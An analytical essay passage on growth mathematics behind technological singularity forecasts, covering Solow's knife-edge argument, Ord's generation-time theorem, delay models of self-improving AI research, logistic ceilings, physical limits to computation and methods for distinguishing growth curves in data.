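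Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, asked what happens if output rises very slightly more than in proportion to capital. He used an exponent of 1.05, at which 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, and thought the difference might be undetectable in data. If a tenth of output is invested each year and the capital stock starts about equal to a year's output, capital initially grows by 10% a year. The formula for t* then gives 1/(0.05 × 0.1), or 200 years, and Solow also calculated that a country like Germany or France would reach infinite output in about that time. For the date to be a million years away, the exponent would have to be about 1.00001, which nobody could tell from 1. Solow concluded that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to rely on the models, since they worked only with an exponent of exactly 1.

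Solow meant this as a reason to distrust the models, not to expect infinite output. Nor does the argument support a singularity date. Even if growth is very unlikely to be exactly exponential, p may be below 1 rather than above it, and Solow thought the limited evidence on returns to capital suggested that it was below.

Other economists have used the same three cases to argue that p must equal 1, the value Solow considered too lucky to be true. The work on the growth of knowledge that Sandberg cites rules out both infinite knowledge at any future date and zero knowledge at any finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 would lead to the first, and an exponent below 1 would lead to the second, because its curve, traced backwards, reaches zero after a finite time. Both this argument and Solow's assume that growth follows a single power law at every size.

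Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, challenged that assumption. Economists choose power laws for convenience, they argue, and exponential growth in the long run needs much less than an exponent of exactly 1. It is enough for the growth rate of knowledge to settle at some positive constant once the stock of knowledge is large. Returns may be increasing, decreasing or alternating on the way there. A simple equation that does this is

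x' = 0.1x²/(1 + x).

Its growth rate is 5% at x = 1, 9.1% at x = 10 and 9.99% at x = 1,000. Doubling x always more than doubles the yearly increase, as with an exponent above 1, but the growth rate never reaches 10%, so there is no singularity. Dalgaard and Kreiner mention one reason the growth rate might level off like this: new ideas often combine old ones, so the supply of possible ideas grows enormously, but people can process only so many of them. Their argument shows that exponential growth need not be a fluke, but it doesn't show that explosive growth is unlikely, because they set explosive growth aside at the outset.

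Another reply to the knife-edge objection is that it counts against any exact growth pattern, not only exponential growth. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) shows that a model needs at least one such exact condition to produce any growth pattern fixed in advance, and names logistic growth as an example. An exactly logistic economy would be as much of a coincidence as an exactly exponential one. This reply is weaker than it may seem, because reaching infinity does not require one exact exponent. An exact p = 2 hyperbola is also a special case, but every exponent above 1 gives a singularity of some kind.

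Ord argues that someone who does not know the form of f should give some separate probability to x·log x, which makes growth faster than exponential but never infinite, especially if the two factors could have separate causes. He considers the objection that if p were drawn at random, the chance of exactly 1 would be zero, and x·log x would seem to lie on "the edge of the edge of the knife". He replies that this reasoning depends mostly on assuming a power law. In his example, x is the number of AI researchers working on better AI, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil had made a similar argument about networks. Doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size.

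Ord is right that the form of f matters as much as the exponent, but his example is sensitive to small changes. If researchers get in one another's way, or ideas become even slightly harder to find, x·log x turns into something like x^0.9·log x, and growth falls below exponential. He concedes that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and says he would regard it as little more than an interesting footnote if growth were continuous. The range becomes much wider when each round of improvement takes time.

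## Allowing for the time each round of growth takes

In an equation of the form x' = f(x), every gain, however small, speeds up further growth at once. Real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. Each sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone and come out louder, so the volume rises in steps, but they are short enough that a smooth curve describes it well enough. When AI systems help to build their successors, a step can last months or years, because a successor contributes nothing until it has been designed and trained.

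Growth in rounds can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds get shorter. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many have ended by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite however steeply the gains rise. For example, a quantity x that starts at 1 and follows x' = x² becomes infinite after one year if growth is continuous. If it instead grows in yearly rounds, adding x² at the end of each, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years it is about 10^208, which is still finite.

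### Solomonoff's accelerating researchers

Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they design, and need two years to double computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

and by the end of year 4 computer speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version of this argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, and credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research.

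The original model, which Solomonoff (1985) set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is smoother and includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

c' = Rx,

x'/x = 0.1733c.

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as the money can buy computers to enlarge it. The second says that computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the number of researchers. The constant 0.1733 is ln 2/4, which gives a doubling every four years when c = 1. Together the equations give

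c' = 0.0866(c² − 1) + R,

which behaves like a power law with p = 2 once c is large. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

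Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he forecast instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years. But in his equations, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the singularity, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. He noted that prices had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. It is hard to see how factories could adopt such inventions every few weeks, so even this milder forecast assumes rounds of growth that are probably too short.

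### Setting a shortest round

Growth stays finite if each round has a minimum length. If no round in the earlier series of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on can take less than a month, the rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. The sixth doubling ends at month 47.5 and the seventh at month 48.5. At month 48, when computer speed would become infinite in the original series, it has therefore risen 64-fold. From then on it doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth.

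Chalmers extends the example by supposing that each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last. If there is no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and speed and intelligence both grow past every finite level. If each generation takes at least one month, only six fit, and the machines become 77% more intelligent.

How much the minimum matters depends on its length:

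| Shortest round | Growth in speed by year 4 | When speed has grown a billionfold (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| six months | 16-fold | year 17 |
| one month | 64-fold | just before year 6 |
| one day | 2,048-fold | 19 days after year 4 |
| one second | 134-million-fold | 2 seconds after year 4 |
| none | infinite | a fraction of a second before year 4 |

A minimum round time of one second keeps speed finite, just as a minimum of six months does. But with one-second rounds, speed has grown by a factor of 10^100 by about five minutes after year 4. For predicting what computers could do in year 5, that is hardly different from a singularity.

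### How much faster each generation has to be

The total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double in every round. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their sum grows without limit. But if the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years.

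Moravec's 1999 equations for computing power V and knowledge W show the same contrast between V = W and V = W². He considered the square because better knowledge might both improve each computer and increase the number of computers to the same extent.

The boundary is very close to the linear case. If the nth generation is n^1.01 times as fast as the first, the total time is finite again, at about 201 years. Ord places the exact boundary at n·log n·log log n and so on, the same pattern of logarithms that separates finite from infinite growth in continuous equations.

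In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Ord cites, Kurzweil considered x' = kx·log x more plausible than a growth exponent above 1. Under this equation, x stays finite at any given time, and its doubling times shrink in the same pattern as the rounds in the linear case. He preferred it because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

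Kurzweil's reason is a sound objection to a literal infinity, but it doesn't favour his equation, because a model with a singularity can still fit growth well until shortly before the predicted date. Choosing between the two kinds of equation requires knowing how much each generation of machines shortens the work on the next.

### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. It is the time one round of a feedback loop takes, however much that round adds. His theorem says that a quantity growing in rounds has a finite-time singularity if and only if

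- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the quantity passes every finite level if the rounds go on forever.

The proof needs no calculus. If the generation times add up without limit, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so the quantity is still finite on that date. If the quantity never passes some fixed level, it stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. So both conditions are necessary. If both hold, let T be the total of the generation times. The quantity passes each finite level in some round, and every round ends before T, so it passes every finite level before T.

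A quantity can meet one condition and still fail the other. In an example of Ord's, each round multiplies x by 2^x while the nth round takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, x becomes 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but it has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, is infinite. In another example, the nth round adds only 1/n, so a million rounds add about 14 in total. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the quantity becomes infinite after about 101 years. The gain per round can shrink, as long as the total gain has no limit.

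This is why Ord wants people to measure generation times rather than doubling times. A doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it adds, so it can fall towards zero when the gain per round grows quickly, even if the rounds stay the same length. In the earlier example with yearly rounds, x rises from 1,806 to 3,263,442 in the fifth round. That is almost 11 doublings in a year, or one every 34 days on average. The average doubling time falls to 17 days in the sixth round and 8 days in the seventh.

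In these figures, the doubling time halves every year, but the number of doublings in a round also doubles, so each round still takes a full year. The sum of all the individual doubling times is therefore infinite, which means there is no singularity. This is clear from the generation time but not from the yearly averages, and someone who plotted only those averages might expect a singularity within weeks.

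### A delay inside the growth equation

A delay can also go straight into a continuous equation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, do this in a model of AI that carries out its own research. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that an improvement helps research only after a deployment delay D. Then

A'(t) = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t − D))^λ.

The last factor is the research done by software already deployed, whose quality is the level reached D months ago. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns ratio is r = λ/β. Without a delay, the model has a singularity whenever r is above 1. Li and colleagues prove that with any fixed delay, however short, the model has no singularity for any value of r.

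The proof replaces A by B = A^β, which turns the equation into

B'(t) = C·B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant. The speed of growth now depends only on the value of B a time D earlier. During the first D months those earlier values all date from before the start. They are known and finite, so B gains a finite amount. The values from these months then determine growth over the next D months, and so on. Each stretch of length D works like a round, and only finitely many stretches fit before any date.

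Growth is still faster than exponential if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With D = 3 months and r = 1.386, which Li and colleagues use as an illustration and not as a forecast, it doubles about every

3 × ln 2/ln 1.386 ≈ 6.4 months.

Doubling the logarithm of a number squares the number. If the logarithm of the improvement doubled about every six months, software that was a million times better than at the start would be 10^12 times better six months later, and 10^24 times better six months after that.

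The model takes a long time to reach this pace, though. With the paper's illustrative values and no delay, A becomes infinite in less than 17 months. In a numerical solution with a three-month delay, A has risen only about tenfold by then, and takes more than three and a half years to rise a millionfold. A delay of a few months therefore slows growth considerably, long before A becomes extremely large. A delay of one day would still remove the singularity, but the logarithm of A would eventually double about every two days.

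Li and colleagues limit their theorem to models in which all the feedback passes through the delay. If even 1% of the AI researchers received every improvement immediately, the equation would again contain undelayed feedback with a growth exponent above 1 (about 1.39 with these values), and the singularity would return. Ord notes that it can also return if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough. These exceptions matter less in practice than in mathematics, because no improvement to a real system takes effect instantly.

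### How short real rounds could become

Generation times in AI research differ enormously. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to redesign a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), months to design a better method of pretraining (the main stage of training a model), and decades to replace the technique that prints the most advanced chips. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* similarly finds the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories.

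The fastest loops would not necessarily determine the overall rate of growth. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks AI could shorten many of the slower loops by a large factor, but that each would still include some step that takes a minimum amount of time.

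The effect of a delay depends on whether it shrinks when the researchers get faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that the engineers who design computer chips run as software on those chips, and that their robots speed up with them. If the engineers work at 64 times human speed, a stall in progress that takes ten years of their own time lasts about eight calendar weeks. This kind of delay shrinks along with the rounds of growth, so it need not prevent a singularity. But a chemical reaction takes just as long no matter how fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky suggests that if physical sensors and manipulators are the bottleneck, their speed should replace the speed of computers in the equation. He calls the scenario unrealistic and doubts that physics permits infinite computation in a finite time.

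He also distinguished engineers who run on their own chips from engineers who only use them. He guessed that giving the human engineers of 2008 computers from 2018 would have cut the time they needed for a doubling from 18 months to perhaps 17. The series of halving rounds assumes that thinking time is nearly the only limit on research, and he thought this was far from true for human chip designers.

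Better AI might even make some rounds longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation may not shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take increasing resources. If more capable models take longer to test, the generation time could grow along with the gain per round. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

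A minimum generation time is a strong argument against a literal infinity, but a much weaker one against rapid change. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinitely many generations, but still thinks speed and intelligence could far exceed the human level in a relatively short time. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the length of the delay determines how soon anyone can see that a feedback loop is accelerating, so a long delay could hide an acceleration that has already begun.

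Growth doesn't need to accelerate to be dangerous. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant. The growth curve keeps its shape and there is no singularity, but each year brings as much progress as humans would make in a decade. He warns that safety research, and society's ability to understand and respond to new systems, might not speed up to match.

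## Estimating where growth levels off

A minimum time per round keeps growth finite on every date, but doesn't stop it. Growth stops when it runs out of something, such as food, customers, energy or possible improvements. The simplest equation with such a limit is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations:

x' = kx(1 − x/K).

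Here K is the ceiling, and 1 − x/K is the unused share of it. When x is far below K, this share is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, the share shrinks towards zero.

The growth rate, x'/x, is k(1 − x/K), so it falls from the start, though at first by too little to notice. It drops to half of k when x is half the ceiling K, and to a tenth of k when x is 90% of K.

### Solving the logistic equation

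The equation becomes easy to solve once the growth already achieved is divided by the growth still to come:

y = x/(K − x).

The slope of y is Kx'/(K − x)². Putting in kx(K − x)/K for x' leaves kx/(K − x), which is ky. So y grows exponentially forever, while x = Ky/(1 + y) always stays below K. Written out in full, the solution is

x(t) = K/(1 + ((K − x0)/x0)·e^(−kt)).

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, with k = 10% a year and a ceiling of 1,000.

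| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Growth rate of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 23 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.9% |
| 46 | 99 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 69 | about 1,000 | about 500 | 5% |
| 92 | 9,900 | 908 | 0.9% |
| 115 | 99,000 | 990 | 0.1% |

The yearly increase is largest at the inflection point, K/2, where the curve stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards. In the example, the quantity reaches this point in year 69, when it is growing by 25 a year. The second half of the curve mirrors the first, and the remaining gap to K shrinks about tenfold every 23 years.

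The quantity reaches K/2 when y = 1, at time ln(K/x0 − 1)/k. A ceiling ten times higher therefore delays the midpoint by ln 10/k, or 23 years. Even a ceiling a billion times higher delays it by 207 years. A forecaster with a poor estimate of the ceiling can still estimate roughly when exponential growth will end, but not how large the quantity will be by then.

### Ceilings on faster growth

Growth that would otherwise reach infinity can level off too. Ord suggests subtracting a damping term from the growth equation x' = f(x):

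x' = f(x) − f(x)²/M,

where M is a large constant. The damping term is negligible at first, but it cancels f(x) completely once f(x) reaches M. With f(x) = kx and M = kK, this is the logistic equation.

With f(x) = 0.1x², undamped growth goes from 1 to infinity in 10 years. Setting M to 100,000 makes growth stop at x = 1,000 again. The quantity is 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and about 830 at year 10, and it passes 990 six days later. The climb from 100 to 990 takes six weeks, compared with 68 years on the logistic curve. If the ceiling is ten times higher, growth reaches half the ceiling only five days later. The singularity date of the undamped equation is still informative here because growth reaches its ceiling at about that time, wherever the ceiling is.

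A limit can also apply to the speed of growth. Growth eventually becomes linear if the yearly increase has a maximum, or exponential if the percentage growth rate has one. Ord thinks AI research could meet two limits in turn. Progress would accelerate as AI took over the work, become a fast exponential once the generation time reached its minimum, and later level off as the room for improvement ran out.

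### Limits of chips, algorithms and data

Estimating a ceiling requires knowing what the growth uses up, how much of it there is, and how much each unit of growth needs. The doubling time then shows when exponential growth would reach that ceiling. If several ceilings apply to the same quantity, the lowest one limits it first.

Ord objects to the common assumption that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and lists several limits on AI. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data leave out much of what people know but never put into words. A self-improving system might also stall below all these limits because of flaws it started with. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would struggle to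 predict chaotic systems.

He doesn't put numbers on these ceilings, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present. The ceilings also apply to particular technologies, so a limit on silicon chips limits computing as a whole only if nothing replaces silicon.

### Successive S-curves

The logistic curve is often called an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows one. He argued in his 2001 essay that a method provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a different method takes over. He counted five such methods in computing, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but argues that together they form a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

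Who is right depends on how far each new technology raises the ceiling. Suppose each raises it a thousandfold and growth in between is 10% a year. Growth can continue at 10% if a new technology arrives every 69 years. In response to the replacement argument, *There will be no singularity* (Modis, 2011) argues that periods of slow growth separate successive curves. But if these periods stretched the interval to 100 years, the average growth rate would fall only to about 7% a year, and long-run growth would still be exponential.

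The chain levels off if the gains shrink fast enough. For example, successive technologies might raise the ceiling 1,000-fold, then 32-fold, then 5.6-fold, with each factor the square root of the one before. The total gain would never exceed a millionfold, however many technologies followed.

Modis looks for signs of saturation in product life cycles. In his model, the component S-curves last longest in the middle of the enclosing curve and get shorter towards its end. Microsoft took more than five years to replace Windows XP, but only about half as long to replace each of the next two versions. Modis concluded in 2012 that Windows was 69% to 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. Microsoft then took more than six years to replace Windows 10, released in 2015, which was longer than it had taken to replace XP.

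Modis also has a more general argument that little growth remains. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and he says the two can no longer be confused. A process that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. For an upper limit, he argues that nothing below about 10% of its final size can seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its adult height is vulnerable to rabbits. Computers had already seriously affected society, so they could have at most about a tenfold increase left.

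The lower limit follows from the logistic equation, but the upper limit is only an analogy. A computer's abilities depend on its power, and today's computers are no less useful because a much more powerful one may exist one day.

### The record of computing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Modis expected at most three more doublings after 2012, an eightfold increase. Intel's largest processor that year, Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Modis was plotting Intel's processors and Blackwell is a graphics processor, but he meant the limit to apply to chips in general. His forecast for internet use was also too low. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union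 to level off at 33% of the population, and roughly three-quarters of the world's people are now online.

Logistic forecasts can work. Modis fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 and projected a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, which agreed with the figures up to 1995. But an epidemic has a limited number of people to infect, and Modis had no similar count of how many transistors a chip could hold.

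Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. In remarks quoted on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. He adds that nobody looking at the chart could tell where vacuum tubes replaced relays or transistors replaced tubes. If so, computing did not go through the long lulls that Modis describes.

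But Kurzweil also claimed that growth was speeding up. By his count in 2001, the doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s, and then to one. His later figures show a doubling every 16 months, which is a slowdown. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that a thousand dollars should have bought about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, and that even Kurzweil's data fall short of this by a factor of 100. At one doubling every 16 months, that is a lag of almost nine years.

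Other estimates are lower still. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions recent analyses with a doubling time of two to three years, but argues that Kurzweil's trend has held from 1900 to 2023. Its only new evidence is a single graphics card added to his chart, which can't settle the matter because a tenfold shortfall looks small on a chart that covers more than a century. Over 18 years, a doubling time of two to three years gives a gain of 64-fold to 512-fold, while Kurzweil's figures give 11,200-fold, a gap so large that the two sides are almost certainly measuring different things.

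If the slower figures are right, the growth rate of computing has fallen by at least half since 2001. A slower exponential fits this better than a logistic curve does. A logistic quantity whose growth rate has halved is at the midpoint of its curve and can double only once more, but computing kept doubling.

The record doesn't yet cover what happens after silicon. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over, but integrated circuits are still in use after more than sixty years. Every change from one technology to the next on his chart took place before 1970.

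### Modis's milestones

Modis also applies the logistic curve to progress as a whole. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he writes that an exponential trend in the pace of change implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that he saw none. His logistic trend put the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances that included AI.

Modis gives his current position in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). He lists 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to AI, and treats them as equally important. He takes a milestone to have added more complexity per year if the next one followed sooner. He fits the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve to the first 13 values. The fitted curve peaks between the internet and AI, and he expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050.

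However, the data contain no downturn. The last four gaps between his milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. The predicted decline comes entirely from the choice of a curve that has to fall eventually. He now dates AI to 2023, ten years before his earlier forecast for the next milestone. He acknowledges that the method is approximate and the choice of milestones subjective.

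### Energy and space

Physical limits apply to every technology, so they can cap a whole chain of S-curves. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Murphy assumes that the world's energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) grows by 2.3% a year, roughly the historical rate, which makes it ten times larger every century. In just over 400 years, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the same time. In 1,300 years, energy use would equal the Sun's entire output.

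Murphy uses this to illustrate how absurd blind extrapolation becomes, not to make a prediction. The limit on energy use is more useful than his dates for judging singularity claims. Energy use on Earth can't rise even 10,000-fold, however people produce the energy, yet growth of 30% a year would multiply energy use by 10,000 in 35 years.

The economy could keep growing after energy use levels off, since people can learn to get more value from each unit of energy. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute over this, often between natural scientists who stress finite resources and economists who stress productivity and substitution. Murphy replies that efficiency has limits too, and gives the example of LED lamps, which are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. He also thinks that if the economy kept growing while its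 use of resources stayed flat, food and energy would become such a small share of spending that one person could buy them all up and raise the price. This argument is weaker than his heat calculation, because farming already makes up only about 1% of the American economy and nobody has cornered the food supply.

Moving into space would avoid the heat problem, but the speed of light would still limit growth. A civilisation spreading in all directions at nearly that speed fills a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows as t³. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 3% a year after 100 years of expansion and 0.3% after 1,000 years. Exponential growth in the use of matter or energy cannot continue under that limit. Murphy's extrapolation reaches the output of all the galaxy's stars within 2,400 years, which is impossible because light takes 100,000 years to cross the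 galaxy.

### Ultimate limits on computing

The physical limit on computing speed is much higher. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) uses a result from quantum mechanics to show that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) logical operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each one down and leaves the maximum total rate unchanged. If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass as energy for computing, its limit would be 5.4×10^50 operations per second.

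Such a machine would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach the limit. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10^40 operations per second. That is still 100,000 times the 10^35 that Kurzweil projects for the computing power produced worldwide each year in the mid-2040s.

Heat is a more serious obstacle to Kurzweil's figure. Erasing a bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T here is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10^−21 joules. If each of the 10^35 calculations per second in Kurzweil's total for 2045 erased just one bit, even chips as efficient as physics allows would need at least 290 terawatts, or 16 times the world's present energy use. Lloyd points out that computers can in principle avoid this heat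 by using reversible operations, which erase nothing, and that engineers have built circuits of this kind.

The expansion of the universe sets a still more distant limit. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine machines that travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Because the expansion is accelerating, energy can return from only an eighth of the volume within the cosmic horizon, and the beams lose seven-eighths of their energy on the way. The expansion also sets a minimum temperature below which a computer can't cool itself without using energy, and therefore a minimum energy for processing each bit. Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilisation can ever process more than 1.35×10^120 bits, and that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. These figures are consistent, because growth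 from a single bit would reach the limit after 399 doublings, or about 600 years at one doubling every 18 months.

These ceilings rule out infinite computing power but still allow enormous change. A thousand dollars bought roughly 10^14 operations per second in 2023. If that hardware weighs about a kilogram, its speed could double 86 times before reaching Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter, and the billionfold rise behind Kurzweil's 2045 date takes only 30 doublings. To refute a threshold claim, a ceiling must lie below the threshold.

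## Telling exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth apart in data

On an ordinary chart of size against time, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth all curve upwards at first, so people can't tell them apart by eye. But each becomes a straight line on a suitable chart, and people judge straightness much better than curvature.

### Three plots

The first step is to plot the logarithm of the size against time. Exponential growth is a straight line on this plot, super-exponential growth bends upwards, and logistic growth bends downwards.

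The next step is to plot the reciprocal, 1/x, against time. For the hyperbola C/(t* − t), the reciprocal is (t* − t)/C, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. The reciprocal of an exponential falls by the same percentage every year, so it flattens out and never reaches zero. Yakovenko (2025) applies this plot to world population in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, and says physicists commonly use it for quantities that go to infinity.

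The remaining plot shows the growth rate against size. Between two measurements x1 and x2, taken at times t1 and t2, the average growth rate is ln(x2/x1)/(t2 − t1).

| Type of growth | Logarithm against time | Reciprocal against time | Growth rate against size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | straight | flattens out towards zero | flat |
| Hyperbolic, p = 2 | bends upwards | straight, reaches zero at t* | rises in a straight line |
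| Logistic | bends downwards, levels off at ln K | levels off at 1/K | falls in a straight line to zero at K |

The hyperbola 10/(10 − t), read every two years from year 0, gives 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5. The logarithm rises by 0.22, 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69 between readings, so its plot bends upwards as the growth rate climbs from 11% to 35% a year. The reciprocals are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which lie on a straight line that reaches zero in year 10.

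Measurement errors affect the growth-rate plot most. If each reading may be 5% too high or too low, a true growth rate of 10% between two yearly readings can appear as anything from about 0% to 20%. With readings ten years apart, the error in the annual rate shrinks to about one percentage point, but the plot has far fewer points.

The reciprocal is straight only if p = 2. For any other growth exponent above 1, it helps to plot the current doubling time, meaning the time a doubling would take if the growth rate stayed as it is. For every p above 1, the earlier formula for t* gives a current doubling time of

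ln 2 × (p − 1) × (t* − t).

This plot falls in a straight line to zero at t*, whatever the value of p. For an exponential, the same plot is flat, and for Moravec's double exponential, it falls more and more slowly without reaching zero.

### Singularity dates that recede

A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a falling curve always hits zero if extended far enough. If a quantity grows exponentially at 10% a year, a line fitted to its reciprocal hits zero about ten years after the stretch it was fitted to. A forecaster in year 0 would therefore predict a singularity in year 10, and one in year 50 would predict year 60. A hyperbola with p = 2 gives the same date each time. Any such fit is therefore worth repeating with the latest years left out, to see whether the predicted date moves.

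The check also works when growth rates really are rising. In Ord's example, monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on makes a quantity grow only as e^(0.05t²), which never reaches a singularity. The current doubling times in the first three months are 6.9, 3.5 and 2.3 months. A line through the first two values reaches zero in month 3, which would wrongly suggest an imminent singularity. A line through the values for months 2 and 3 reaches zero in month 5, and one through the values for months 9 and 10 reaches zero in month 19.

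### Why a free choice of t* flatters a fit

Forecasters often fit the more general formula C/(t* − t)^α, where α equals 1/(p − 1). Taking logarithms gives

ln x = ln C − α·ln(t* − t),

so the data should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the time remaining until t*. But nobody knows t* in advance. The forecaster has to choose it before drawing the plot, and the choice stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis.

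Even an exponential looks straight on this plot if t* is late enough. The steepness at any moment is the growth rate multiplied by the time remaining until t*. If a quantity grows at 10% a year for ten years and t* is set at year 100, the steepness falls only from 0.1 × 100 = 10 to 0.1 × 90 = 9, so the plot is hard to distinguish from a straight line. A close fit to the hyperbolic formula is therefore poor evidence of a singularity, because the formula includes exponential growth as a limiting case and has one more adjustable constant, so it can always fit the data at least as closely as an exponential.

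A later singularity date can also be offset by a larger exponent. Yakovenko discusses how Johansen and Sornette fitted world population data with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found α values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers all three close enough to 1, given the scatter in the data, to be consistent with a simple hyperbola. If so, the plot leaves the date uncertain by at least twenty years. A forecaster who publishes a single t* from this kind of plot should also say which other dates fit about as well.

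### How little early data reveal about a ceiling

While a logistic quantity is far below its ceiling, its growth rate hardly depends on where the ceiling is. For example, if a quantity would grow at 10% a year without a ceiling, then at size 10 it grows at 9.9% a year with a ceiling of 1,000 and at 9.99% with a ceiling of 10,000. Telling these ceilings apart requires detecting a difference of 0.09 percentage points in the growth rate.

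Epidemics provide the best-documented test, because forecasters had to make predictions during the growth phase and soon learned the outcome. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to the active COVID-19 cases that Spain had reported by 29 March 2020. The model fitted those figures well, but gave only a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% probability that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, just after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low. Still, less than three weeks before the peak, a model that fitted the data well left the outcome uncertain.

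Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate error-free data for an epidemic that the lockdown fails to control, then tried to predict its course from the growth phase alone. The possible paths still varied widely, and 3% of them showed the epidemic under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Their model isn't a simple logistic curve, but fitting one poses the same difficulty, because small differences in the fitted constants have no visible effect during the growth phase but lead to large differences later.

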